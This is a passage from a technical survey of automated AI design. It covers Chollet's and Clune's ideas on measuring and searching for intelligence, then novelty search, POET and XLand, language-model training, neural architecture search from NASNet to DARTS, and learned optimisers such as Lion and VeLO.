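- C is a *curriculum*, the particular training a system goes through, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system solves the task, so a system that often fails gets less.
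- P, for *priors*, is the fraction of the task's shortest solution that the system contained before training.
- E, for *experience*, is the relevant new information the system received in training, as a fraction of the length of that solution.
- GD, for *generalisation difficulty*, is the fraction of the solution that is still missing even if one has the untrained system and the shortest program that was perfect in training.

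Suppose the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits. A system starts with 200 of them, so P = 0.2, and gets another 300 from training, so E = 0.3. It must work out the remaining 500 itself, so GD = 0.5 and the ratio GD/(P + E) is 0.5/0.5 = 1. A slower learner with the same start needs to see everything twice to learn it, so its E is 0.6 and its ratio falls to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. These lengths again refer to shortest programs, so this formula, like Legg and Hutter's, can't be computed.

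Under the definition, a task counts for nothing if the simplest program that was perfect in training also works afterwards. Chollet concludes that intelligence is not curve-fitting. He illustrates this with points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly. This argument is hard to reconcile with the evidence that networks generalise largely because they prefer simple functions. The example also makes simple rules look a little worse than they are, since "greater than −0.3" is almost as simple and fits all three points. Arguably, it mainly shows that two points are too few to settle on a rule.

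Chollet writes that building an intelligent system can be treated as an optimisation problem, with a computable approximation of his formula as the objective. In an automated search, the outer loop should score how efficiently each candidate learns, while the candidate acquires skills in the inner loop. The outer loop could give candidates tasks that neither they nor their makers had seen, and count how many examples each needed to reach a fixed level of skill. The candidates would have to start with similar knowledge, because nobody can measure prior knowledge precisely. Chollet built ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, roughly along these lines.

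Chollet also rejects a universal scale. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but worse than a crude rule of thumb at finding the longest. Human intelligence is therefore specialised too, and he would measure machines on tasks that matter to people. That seems better than Legg and Hutter's weights for anyone who wants general-purpose AI, although someone must decide which tasks matter.

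*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. A more practical reason for an outer loop not to score designs on efficiency alone is that general-purpose AI has to do the work as well as learn it. A fast learner that knows almost nothing would be of little use at first.

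### When the score misleads

Even a perfect definition of intelligence might be a poor guide for a search. Clune expects any direct score for general intelligence to be sparse and deceptive.

A *sparse* score is the same for nearly all candidates. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests. Every bacterium fails completely, so the tests can't guide selection until something about as clever as a child appears by chance.

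A *deceptive* score rises along a path that stops short of the goal, so it leads the search into a dead end. A company that rewarded engineers for slightly faster ways to heat food would have got better stoves, but the microwave oven came out of radar research. Clune thinks a fixed target can still work when the learner is close to having the skill, but not for a goal as distant as general intelligence.

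Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied deception with a simulated robot that had to cross a maze in a limited time. A neural network steered the robot, and an evolutionary method called NEAT altered the network and gradually added parts to it. In one version of the experiment, the score was how close the robot finished to the goal. In another, called *novelty search*, the score was

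ρ(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

where x is the point at which the robot finished, and the neighbours are the finishing points of other robots in the current population and in an archive of past ones. This score contains no information about the goal. The experimenters only checked whether any robot had reached it. As a further comparison, they gave robots random scores. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

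| Maze | Closeness to goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, robots scored on closeness to the goal gathered in a dead end near it, because the way out first led further away. Scoring closeness was no more useful than giving random scores. Novelty search solved the maze after about 35,000 trials on average. On the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as scoring closeness. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison with other mazes. Novelty search again did much better than scoring closeness on a hard maze, and on the most deceptive one, scoring closeness failed in all 100 runs.

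The maze results show that straight-line distance to the goal was a bad score, but they don't quite support the conclusion that ambitious searches should have no objective. Distance along the corridors would have led every robot to the goal, although calculating it requires knowing the way through. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley claim that scores become less informative as goals become more ambitious. That is plausible for general intelligence, since nobody knows which steps lead to it.

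The experiment's design also helped novelty search. Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by where a robot finished, so in a closed maze, a search that kept finding new finishing places would eventually reach the goal. When they removed two outer walls, robots could be novel by wandering into the empty space in slightly different directions, and novelty search nearly always failed. In the closed maze, it worked almost as well when they described each robot by 200 points along its path, so the number of possible behaviours was not the main problem. Novelty search seems to need surroundings in which new behaviour requires new skill. An AI system, by contrast, can produce endless new kinds of nonsense, so someone has to define which differences are interesting.

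Clune agrees that novelty is not enough, because selecting for it does not favour candidates that perform well. He prefers *quality-diversity* methods, which keep the best candidate of each type. A search for walking robots might keep the fastest tall and heavy one and the fastest short and light one. If altering one robot produces a robot of another type that is faster than the current best of that type, the new robot replaces it. These methods use scores again, but a candidate competes only with others of its own type, so an odd design can survive long enough to become useful.

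### Generating the tasks as well

Quality-diversity methods still need an environment, and a search in a fixed environment will run out of things to learn. Clune notes that no amount of practice at virtual football will teach an agent to write poetry. This is another of his reasons for generating environments too. He hopes that general intelligence will eventually emerge as the solution to some of these environments, and that people will recognise it without having defined it.

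*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) tests the idea with the obstacle courses for walking robots. It starts with flat ground and an untrained robot, and then repeats three operations:

1. *New courses.* When a robot scores at least 200 on its own course, POET can copy the course with changes, such as wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground. It tries a robot on the copy and rejects the course if the score is below 50 or above 300. It gives priority to courses unlike the existing ones, and removes the oldest when there are too many.
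2. *Training.* Each robot practises on its own course. POET tries 512 slightly different versions of the robot's weights and moves the weights towards those that did best.
3. *Transfer.* From time to time, POET tries the robots on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

A robot solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points. The researchers chose five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new robots directly on each of them, five times per course. The best score on each course was between 13.6 and 39.6 points. The robots had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stand still, because the penalty for falling was 100 points. Pursuing a higher score had led them to a dead end, which POET's robots had got past by training on a gradual sequence of courses.

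The researchers also tried a simpler curriculum, which went from flat ground directly towards the target course in small steps and used as much training as POET had. It often reached the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones. With transfers switched off, POET solved no courses in the hardest category. One exchange helps explain why transfers matter. A robot on flat ground had learned to move along on its knees, which worked well enough there. Its copy on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up and jump. When that copy returned to flat ground, it replaced the kneeling robot and eventually scored 349, while the kneeling robot never got beyond 309 with the same amount of training.

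The comparisons somewhat favour POET, because the targets were courses it had already solved. The POET paper acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance, which is presumably what someone searching for general-purpose AI would want. The courses could contain only a few kinds of obstacle, up to a maximum size, and the robot's body never changed. Even so, each of the main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says the original had trouble balancing invention against optimisation.

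A richer generator can produce more interesting tasks, but the search also has to get through more useless ones. Clune's group experimented with neural networks that generate training data, which could in principle represent any environment. One network produced images for training a digit classifier. The images were unrecognisable, yet the classifier learned four times faster from them than from real digits. However, that experiment could judge the generated images against a fixed target, real digits. Clune considers it an open question how to score a generator without such a target.

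DeepMind tried a much larger set of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, which generates three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games. DeepMind trained a population of agents by reinforcement learning, and each new generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The team scored agents on the distribution of their results across many tasks, so that high scores on some games could not hide complete failure on others, and revised this measure as the agents improved. The final agents could do something useful on nearly all the held-out tasks, and the few on which they failed completely were impossible for people too. DeepMind's 2023 successor, AdA, improved at unfamiliar XLand games within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did, without changing its weights. This fast learning is close to what Chollet wants to measure,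 but every task came from the same generator, with the same physics and similar objects, so these results are weak evidence of ability outside XLand.

More recent generators start from models already trained on human data. DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user can explore for a few minutes. Three months later, DeepMind described SIMA 2, an agent that could follow instructions in such worlds. In experiments on self-improvement, a language model set tasks for SIMA 2 and estimated how well the agent had done.

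Absolute Zero, a method published by Andrew Zhao and colleagues in May 2025, applies a similar idea to reasoning. A language model invents small programming puzzles, such as working out what a program will print, and then tries to solve them. A computer checks the answers by running the program. The model's reward for inventing a puzzle is zero if it always or never solves it, and otherwise 1 minus the fraction of its attempts that succeed. This is much like POET's rule that a course must be neither too easy nor too hard.

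These systems depend on a reliable way to mark the answers. R-Zero, another method from 2025, also had a language model set its own problems, but it accepted the most common answer as the right one. The share of these answers that were correct fell from about 79 to 63 percent over three rounds. The random neural-network games in *GREMLIN* avoid this difficulty because the game calculates the reward, although it is unclear which of the skills they teach are useful elsewhere. So a program can now generate an almost unlimited number of tasks in mathematics, programming and simulated worlds, but tasks such as giving good legal advice are harder because marking the answers takes judgement.

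Chollet's objection also applies to generated tasks. He advises against tests for which anyone can produce unlimited new examples, because developers can then get a high score through practice. An outer loop can reasonably use such tasks to train its candidates, but it needs different tasks to score them.

### The counterexample of text prediction

Large language models are a serious problem for the view that fitting cannot produce general ability. Their main training is plain fitting to a large collection of text, scored by how well the model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Its loss there is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit if p is 1/2 and 10 bits if p is 1/1024. Training uses gradient descent to reduce the average loss.

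OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it described in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. OpenAI did not train the model specifically to translate or do arithmetic, but GPT-3 could do some of both after seeing a few examples in its input. It added three-digit numbers correctly about 80 percent of the time. The developers searched the training text for 2,000 such sums and found only 17, so the model was not simply looking up answers as Chollet's table would. GPT-3's successors began with the same kind of training and can do a much wider range of work.

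Text prediction largely avoids the two failures Clune describes. The score isn't sparse, because every token gives some feedback. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that assigns them all equal probability has a loss of 15.6 bits per token. It can reduce this gradually by learning which words are common, then which words tend to go together, and later grammar, facts and the steps of an argument. The score doesn't seem to be very deceptive either, since early lessons such as grammar remain useful for later ones. Nobody had a theory that predicted how much models could learn this way.

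Human writing gave language models much of what an open-ended search would have to discover. It contains an enormous number of problems that people thought worth solving, often with worked solutions, in texts ranging from nursery rhymes to research papers. Developers did not have to define intelligence, because intelligent people had produced the data. Language models are therefore strong evidence that fitting a model to a record of broad abilities can produce broad abilities, but much weaker evidence that fitting could produce them without one. The difference hardly matters for a practical search, which can start from the existing record, but it does matter for Clune's original hope of starting from simple beginnings.

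Chollet's complaint that a system can gain skill from large amounts of training data without being intelligent also applies in part to GPT-3. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, less than a two-thousandth of the text that GPT-3 learned from. But that training gave GPT-3 more than a collection of separate skills. It can learn a task from a few examples in its input, which is the kind of learning Chollet wants a measure of intelligence to capture.

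Prediction has a serious weakness as a score, because where most writers make a mistake, a model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake. Training on rewards can correct this by favouring answers that people like or that turn out to be right. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings to train versions of GPT-3, and raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a language model mainly by rewarding correct final answers to problems whose answers a computer could check. The model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. It also began to write longer chains of thought and to go back over its own steps, although this training included no examples of either.

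A reward for the final answer is a sparse score, and it is useful only because the model was trained on text first. If a model solves a problem one time in six, sixteen attempts will include at least one success about 95 percent of the time, so there is usually something to reinforce. A network with random weights would almost never succeed, so there would be almost nothing to reinforce.

Researchers disagree about how much ability reward training adds. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that, given many attempts at each problem, models without reward training could solve at least as many problems as models with it. This suggests that reward training mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. But researchers at Nvidia reported the same year that longer reward training led to solutions the original model did not find, even with the largest number of attempts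 they tried.

An outer loop could similarly start by ranking candidates by their loss on text, because early candidates would all fail harder tests. Once some began to pass, the loop could score how quickly candidates learn unfamiliar tasks. The people running the search would have to decide when to switch, because two designs can predict text equally well but learn new tasks at different speeds.

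## Searching over network architectures

An outer loop that can score designs still needs designs to try. Outer loops have their longest track record in searching over network architectures, a field called *neural architecture search* that was most active between about 2016 and 2021. The field's early successes were part of Clune's evidence that learning would replace hand design, so its results since then are a fair test of his argument.

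### One complete search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a network that would classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A second neural network, the *controller*, proposed the designs. For each layer, it chose the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers would feed into it. The controller gave every option a probability, and the program drew one at random. The search repeated four steps:

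1. The controller proposes a network.
2. Gradient descent trains the network on 45,000 images, going through them 50 times.
3. The program tests the network on another 5,000 images. The reward R is the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed. Cubing spreads the good networks apart, so that accuracies of 92 and 94 percent become rewards of 0.78 and 0.83.
4. The program adjusts the controller so that the choices behind a better-than-usual network become more likely.

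The last step moves the controller's weights in the direction

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log P(a)

where b is a running average of earlier results, P(a) is the probability the controller gave to choice a, and the sum runs over all the choices in the network. Suppose the controller gives each of the four filter heights a probability of 1/4, and the program draws 3. Behind each probability is a raw score, and the slope of log P(3) is 0.75 for the score of option 3 and −0.25 for each of the others. If the network earned 0.83 and the average is 0.78, the program multiplies these slopes by 0.05, and height 3 becomes slightly more likely. After a below-average result, it would become less likely.

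Gradient methods can't optimize an architecture directly because its design choices are discrete, but they can train the controller by adjusting the probabilities it assigns to those choices. However, each network receives only one score, which is credited to every choice in it, including choices that made no difference. These errors average out only over a great many networks.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most neural-network training. The search took 28 days according to *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), a follow-up by Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, but two weeks according to a survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023).

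The first version of the search produced a 15-layer network that misclassified 5.50 percent of the test images. The paper became famous for an error of 3.65 percent, which took more human help. Researchers placed *pooling* layers, which shrink the image, at two fixed depths and had the controller design the layers in blocks of three, which lowered the error to 4.47 percent. They then added 40 filters to every layer and separately tuned the winning network's training settings. DenseNet, a hand-designed network, had an error of 3.74 percent in a comparable version and 3.46 percent in a more efficient one. So the search, with human help, roughly equalled the best hand-designed networks on this test.

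### Making the search cheaper

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues searched for a *cell*, a small group of layers, and built the whole network by stacking copies of it. The copies share a layout but not weights. A cell is much quicker to search for than a full network, and it can be reused. The team ran the search on CIFAR-10 using 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, then stacked more copies of the winning cell to make a network for ImageNet. This network, NASNet, classified 82.7 percent of ImageNet's test images correctly. It was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best published hand-designed network and needed 28 percent less computation.

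In 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues replaced the controller with evolution. Their method, *regularised evolution*, keeps a population of cells. At each step it picks a few at random, copies the most accurate one with one small change, and trains the copy. The copy then joins the population and the oldest member is discarded. Discarding the oldest member instead of the worst stops a design from surviving on one lucky training run, because the design lasts only if its copies also do well. The search took 3,150 GPU-days.

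Both methods trained each candidate from scratch and then threw its weights away, which is the kind of waste that Pope saw in evolution. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameters Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, which avoids much of this waste by treating each candidate as part of one large network that contains all the options. A convolution that appears in thousands of candidates has a single set of weights, which all of those candidates use and improve. According to another survey, *AutoML* (2019), an ENAS search takes about ten hours on one GPU. However, shared weights are a compromise between candidates, so a design may score differently with them than it would after training by itself.

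Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made the choice itself continuous. Where a cell could contain either a convolution or a pooling operation, DARTS runs both and adds their outputs together, giving operation i the share

exp(α_i) / Σ exp(α_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. Every α starts at 0, so two options get half each. If the convolution's α rises to 1, its share becomes 73 percent. The shares vary continuously with the α values, so backpropagation can calculate a slope for each α. The search alternates between two steps:

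- It moves the network's weights, w, to reduce the loss L_train on one half of the training images.
- It moves the α values to reduce the loss L_val on the other half.

Evaluating each change to α exactly would require a complete training run, because different operations need different weights. DARTS approximates that run with one training step of size ξ and adjusts α to reduce L_val(w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), α). When the search ends, it keeps only the operations with the largest shares and trains the resulting network from scratch.

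Four runs of this search took four GPU-days in total, and the best cell had an error of 2.76 percent on CIFAR-10. Splitting the data into two halves was essential. When Liu and colleagues adjusted α and w together on all the images, the error rose to 3.56 percent, worse than the 3.29 percent they got from the best of 24 random cells.

### A design in sixty bits

In the DARTS search space, a cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and contains four nodes. Each node takes two of the outputs available so far and applies one of seven operations to each.

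- The first node has only one possible pair of inputs. The second has three outputs to choose from, which makes three pairs, and the third and fourth nodes have six and ten. Together that is 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 wiring patterns.
- The four nodes apply eight operations in all, with seven options for each, which makes 7^8, or about 5.8 million combinations.

Multiplying the two gives about a billion possible cells. The network uses two kinds of cell, one that keeps the image at the same size and one that shrinks it, so there are about 10^18 possible designs.

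No one could test every architecture in the search space, but 60 bits, less than eight characters of text, are enough to specify any one of them. People had already decided everything else, including the seven operations, the number of nodes, the 20 cells in the final network, the places where the image shrinks, the learning rule and the training settings. NASNet's search had more operations to choose from, 13, but the team had picked them because they were common in published networks. Sixty bits are enough only because the search space, like a well-chosen language in Levin's search, already contains most of the solution.

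### Random search as a baseline

If people have filled a search space with good designs, picking from it at random should also work well. Zoph and Le found that their controller did clearly better than random search. But on the later NASNet space, random search was only slightly worse than the controller. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues took this as a sign that they had built the space well.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a proper chance. One version used early stopping. It trained random designs briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this, which let it try more than 700 designs. The other version used shared weights, as ENAS does, but drew every candidate at random. Li and Talwalkar compared the results on CIFAR-10:

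| Search method | GPU-days, including choosing the finalist | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Controller (NASNet-A) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| Regularised evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| DARTS | 5 | 2.76% |
| Random, best of 24 | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

The first two methods searched other spaces, so the fairest comparison is between DARTS and the random methods. DARTS beat random search with shared weights by 0.09 points, or nine of the 10,000 test images, and retraining the same design from different starting weights changed the result by about as much. Random search was somewhat less reliable than the table suggests, since its average error over six complete searches was 2.92 percent.

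On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, the two methods were just as close. The measure is *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. Lower is better. Random search with shared weights reached 55.5 and DARTS 55.7, but a second random search reached only 56.5. A hand-designed network with a more elaborate output stage had already reached 54.4.

Li and Talwalkar also examined twelve papers on new search methods from leading conferences and could not reproduce any of them exactly, because each left out code, random seeds or details of tuning.

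Comparing search methods is difficult when each has its own search space and training settings. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, therefore measured how far each method improved on the average random design from its own space. They tested eight methods on five datasets, and many barely beat that average. Tricks for training the final network had the largest effect on reported accuracy, and the hand-designed overall layout mattered more than the operations the search chose. The designs in a space were so similar in accuracy that a different random seed could change their ranking. The ranking also changed between networks of 8 and 20 cells, which is a problem for methods like DARTS that search with 8 cells and build the final network with 20.

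The NASNet paper shows how much a training trick can matter. A small NASNet had an error of 3.41 percent after ordinary training and 2.65 percent with *cutout*, which blanks out a random square in each training image. That improvement is about eight times the gap between DARTS and random search. The search also helped, since even without cutout the small NASNet was about as accurate as the best DenseNet, with roughly an eighth as many weights.

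Some test spaces also make the problem too easy. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023) found that particular operations, such as a convolution with a 3 × 3 filter, considerably affect a network's accuracy. A search could presumably do quite well in such a space by learning little more than to use these operations.

### What people adopted

A few results did reach widely used systems. Probably the most successful is Swish, which Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le found in 2017 by searching over *activation functions*, the simple functions a network applies to its intermediate numbers. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Swish is x/(1 + e^(−βx)), which with β = 1 turns −1 into about −0.27 and 2 into about 1.76. In 2020 Noam Shazeer combined it by hand with a gate, in which one set of numbers multiplies another, and language models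 such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek use the result. But other researchers had proposed Swish with β = 1 before the search found it. Shazeer's result isn't strong evidence for human insight either, since he had no explanation for why his variants worked and jokingly credited "divine benevolence".

EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le published in 2019, was also very popular. Its results came from both automated search and human design. A search found the smallest network, using building blocks from earlier hand-designed networks for phones. Tan and Le then enlarged it with their own formula. Each step multiplies the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image size by 1.15, which roughly doubles the computation. The largest version in the paper reached 84.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet and was 8.4 times smaller than the best previous convolutional network.

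A team at Google designed the most important language architecture of the period, the *transformer*, by hand and published it in June 2017. Its central operation, *attention*, lets each position in a text draw directly on other positions, however far away they are. Nearly all current large language models are transformers or close relatives. Seven months before the transformer was published, Zoph and Le had searched for a better language network on Penn Treebank. They tried 15,000 of the roughly 6 × 10^16 designs in their search space. Every design in that space was a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and carries a summary forward, so the search could not have found the transformer with any amount of computing.

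Later searches started from the transformer and made smaller improvements. The Evolved Transformer (2019), by David So and colleagues, matched the translation quality of a large transformer with 37.6 percent fewer weights. Google used it in Meena, a research chatbot, but went back to a more ordinary transformer for Meena's successor, LaMDA. So's team then searched over small programs made of basic operations and published the result, Primer, in 2021. They reported that it cut the compute needed to train a language model with 500 million weights by a factor of four. Its two main changes were to square the output of ReLU and to add a small convolution inside attention. Nvidia's Nemotron models use squared ReLU, but Primer as a whole did not replace the transformer.

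### Where the method stands now

In 2025 and 2026, the clearest uses of architecture search in released models have been to make them faster or smaller. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, released in April 2025, began as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. For each layer, Nvidia trained several substitutes that needed less computation to imitate the original, some without attention. A program then picked a combination that lost as little quality as possible within limits on speed and memory. After further training, the result had 253 billion weights. Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, chose the architecture of its LFM2 models (2025) with a search that measured candidates on the actual chips. The resulting design combines short convolutions with a few attention layers.

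Much current research is about where to use full attention, which requires a lot of computation on long texts, and where a less demanding operation is enough. *DASH* (2026) revives the differentiable approach for this purpose, with a search that takes minutes on one GPU, and *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) looks for the right mixture token by token. The choice suits a search well because it involves a few clear options in many places, and a computer can measure how much computation they require.

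Outside such narrow choices, people still have to design the search space by hand. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, point out that the space must be rebuilt for each new kind of task. They collect results on ten varied problems, such as recognising hand gestures from muscle signals and predicting the flow of a fluid. On seven, a network designed by an expert beat a refined version of DARTS. They propose having a language model write the space and then searching it with regularised evolution.

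The large open models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are transformers that people modified by hand. Search may have a bigger role in the strongest closed models, but their developers don't publish enough for outsiders to know.

### Clune's trend, seven years on

In 2019 Clune expected search to replace the hand-design of architectures "in the years and decades to come". So far, the trend among the best-performing networks has been toward hand-designed architectures. In 2020 Google researchers cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, and networks of this kind soon overtook the searched ones in image recognition too. The prediction covers decades, so it could still come true, but the evidence for it is weaker than it was in 2019.

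Clune attributed slow progress to the computing power that architecture search requires. He compared it to training deep networks in 2010, before computers were powerful enough to do it easily. But by 2018, DARTS had already cut the requirement from thousands of GPU-days to four, and developers have since gained far more computing power and used most of it to train larger transformers. Limited computing power may still explain why nobody has run a very broad search with full-size networks, but it can't explain why searches that need little of it didn't become the dominant approach.

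A better explanation is that architecture search had much less freedom than the learning that replaced hand-made features. Gradient descent could set millions of weights and produce features that nobody had listed. Architecture search has mostly picked from lists that people wrote, and when those lists were good, picking at random did nearly as well as searching. This fits the modest version that Byrnes finds plausible, in which automated search adjusts a system that people designed. To find the transformer in 2016, a search would have needed either attention over a whole text among its options or a space of general programs. In a space of general programs, almost every random candidate would have failed to run or learned nothing.

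## Searching for the learning rule

A search over architectures leaves gradient descent in place. In meta-learning, the outer loop looks for the learning rule as well, and a candidate's score is how well something learns under it. David Chalmers, who later made the argument from evolution, tried this on a tiny scale in 1991. He wrote the change in each weight as

w ← w + F(x₁, x₂, …)

where the x's are numbers available at that connection, such as its input, the correct output, and products of the two. F multiplied each one by a coefficient and added up the results. A genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates strings of bits, searched for the coefficients. It found the delta rule, which is gradient descent for a network with one layer. But Chalmers had already put every term the delta rule needs on the list.

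### From empty programs to backpropagation

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, took away nearly all of that help. They searched over complete machine-learning programs, each with three parts:

- *Setup* runs once and fills a small memory with numbers, vectors and matrices.
- *Predict* reads an example and leaves a prediction at a fixed place in memory.
- *Learn* reads the right answer and may change anything in memory.

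To score a program, the outer loop ran Setup, then Predict and Learn on each training example, and finally Predict alone on new examples. The program's instructions came from a list of 65 operations taught before calculus, such as adding two vectors or taking a sine. The list contained no derivatives, so a program could use gradients only if the search built them from arithmetic.

The search used regularised evolution and started from a population of empty programs. A mutation could add or remove an instruction, rewrite a whole part at random, or change one argument.

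Programs that learn are extremely rare in this space. In one test, Real and colleagues allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the length of each part in advance. Even then, only about one random program in ten million beat a hand-written one at fitting a simple linear relationship. On another easy task, the figure was close to one in 10^12. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. In architecture search, by contrast, random choice did nearly as well as any other method.

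The evolutionary search rediscovered backpropagation in a similarly restricted test. A small network with random weights labelled the data, and the search could use only the operations needed to run and train such a network. When there was one network to imitate, the search wrote that network's weights into the program. When there were 100, no fixed weights could match them all, so the search produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation.

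The main experiments allowed nearly all the operations and used pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with each image reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers. Each experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. At the speeds that Real and colleagues report, that is on the order of 10^13 programs, including duplicates that the search recognised and did not train again. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on class pairs that the search had not used. Real and colleagues tuned the best program's constants for full-size images and compared its accuracy on new images with two hand-designed methods:

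| Images (two classes at a time) | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| Small ImageNet | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The evolved program multiplies pairs of inputs together, scales every gradient to the same length, and makes its predictions with the sum of all the weights it had during training. Researchers already knew versions of all three tricks. Removing the last one reduced accuracy the most, by 4.11 points.

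With redundant lines removed, the program has about 17 instructions. Each takes roughly 15 bits to specify, for a total of about 250 bits. A blind search through programs of that length could need up to 2^250 trials, while evolution needed about 2^43. A half-finished program already scored slightly better than an empty one, so evolution could build on each improvement, whereas Levin's universal search makes no use of partial success.

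These results still depended on a good deal of human work. Some programs calculated their step size from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a suitable value on small images, and they failed on large ones until Real and colleagues found and replaced that line. The language also cannot express convolution, and it has no loops, so a deep network would have to evolve one layer at a time. The table compares the program with simple methods that were far from the best image classifiers of 2020.

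### A shorter program to find

Several of the same researchers then applied an outer loop to a smaller problem. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) kept the network, the loss and backpropagation fixed, and searched only for the few lines of code that turn a gradient into a change in the weights. The search began from AdamW, the standard optimiser for large networks, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

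*Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) lists the methods that made the search manageable. The outer loop analysed programs without running them, to weed out faulty and redundant ones. It scored the rest on small proxy runs and retested the winners on progressively larger ones, an arrangement called a funnel. Each search took three days on 100 TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks. After some simplification, the result was Lion:

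- c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)
- m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here g is the gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old gradients fade, and λ pulls the weights towards zero. The sign function keeps only whether c is positive or negative, so apart from the λ term, a weight with c = 0.001 moves as far as one with c = 10. Lion also stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two.

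Lion cut the computation needed to train image-generating models by up to a factor of 2.3. On language models, it did about as well as or somewhat better than Adam, a close relative of AdamW. According to the paper, Lion's advantage grows with the number of examples in each batch, and was small or not statistically significant in some settings. Google used Lion to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

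Jeremy Bernstein and colleagues had already published a similar sign-based rule with momentum in 2018. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, and presents this as independent support for them. That search tested each candidate for only 500 training steps, though, so it may have favoured rules that work well at the start of training.

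Lion has not replaced AdamW for training large language models. The strongest alternative is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues designed by hand in 2024. Moonshot AI used a modified version of Muon to train Kimi K2.

### Networks that train networks

Lion's update rule is a readable three-line formula. An outer loop can also replace the formula with a neural network and search for the network's weights. This makes the search space much larger and smoother, but the resulting rule is no longer readable.

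Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made the largest attempt of this kind to build a general-purpose optimiser, VeLO. For each weight matrix in the network being trained, a small recurrent network generates a tiny second network, which calculates the next change to every weight in the matrix. The researchers chose this two-level structure by hand and kept backpropagation as the source of gradients. The outer loop trained VeLO on a wide range of small learning problems, including image classifiers and transformers, and scored it by the training loss. This training used 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running one chip for more than 300 years.

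Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam on a set of test problems, tuning Adam's step size for each one. VeLO was at least four times as fast on half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14 percent. They presented VeLO as having no hyperparameters to tune, but it must be given the number of training steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out. That paper tested VeLO independently on an industry benchmark and found that the number of steps had to be tuned for each problem. VeLO reduced the training loss no faster than its rivals, and its final results were not reliably better.

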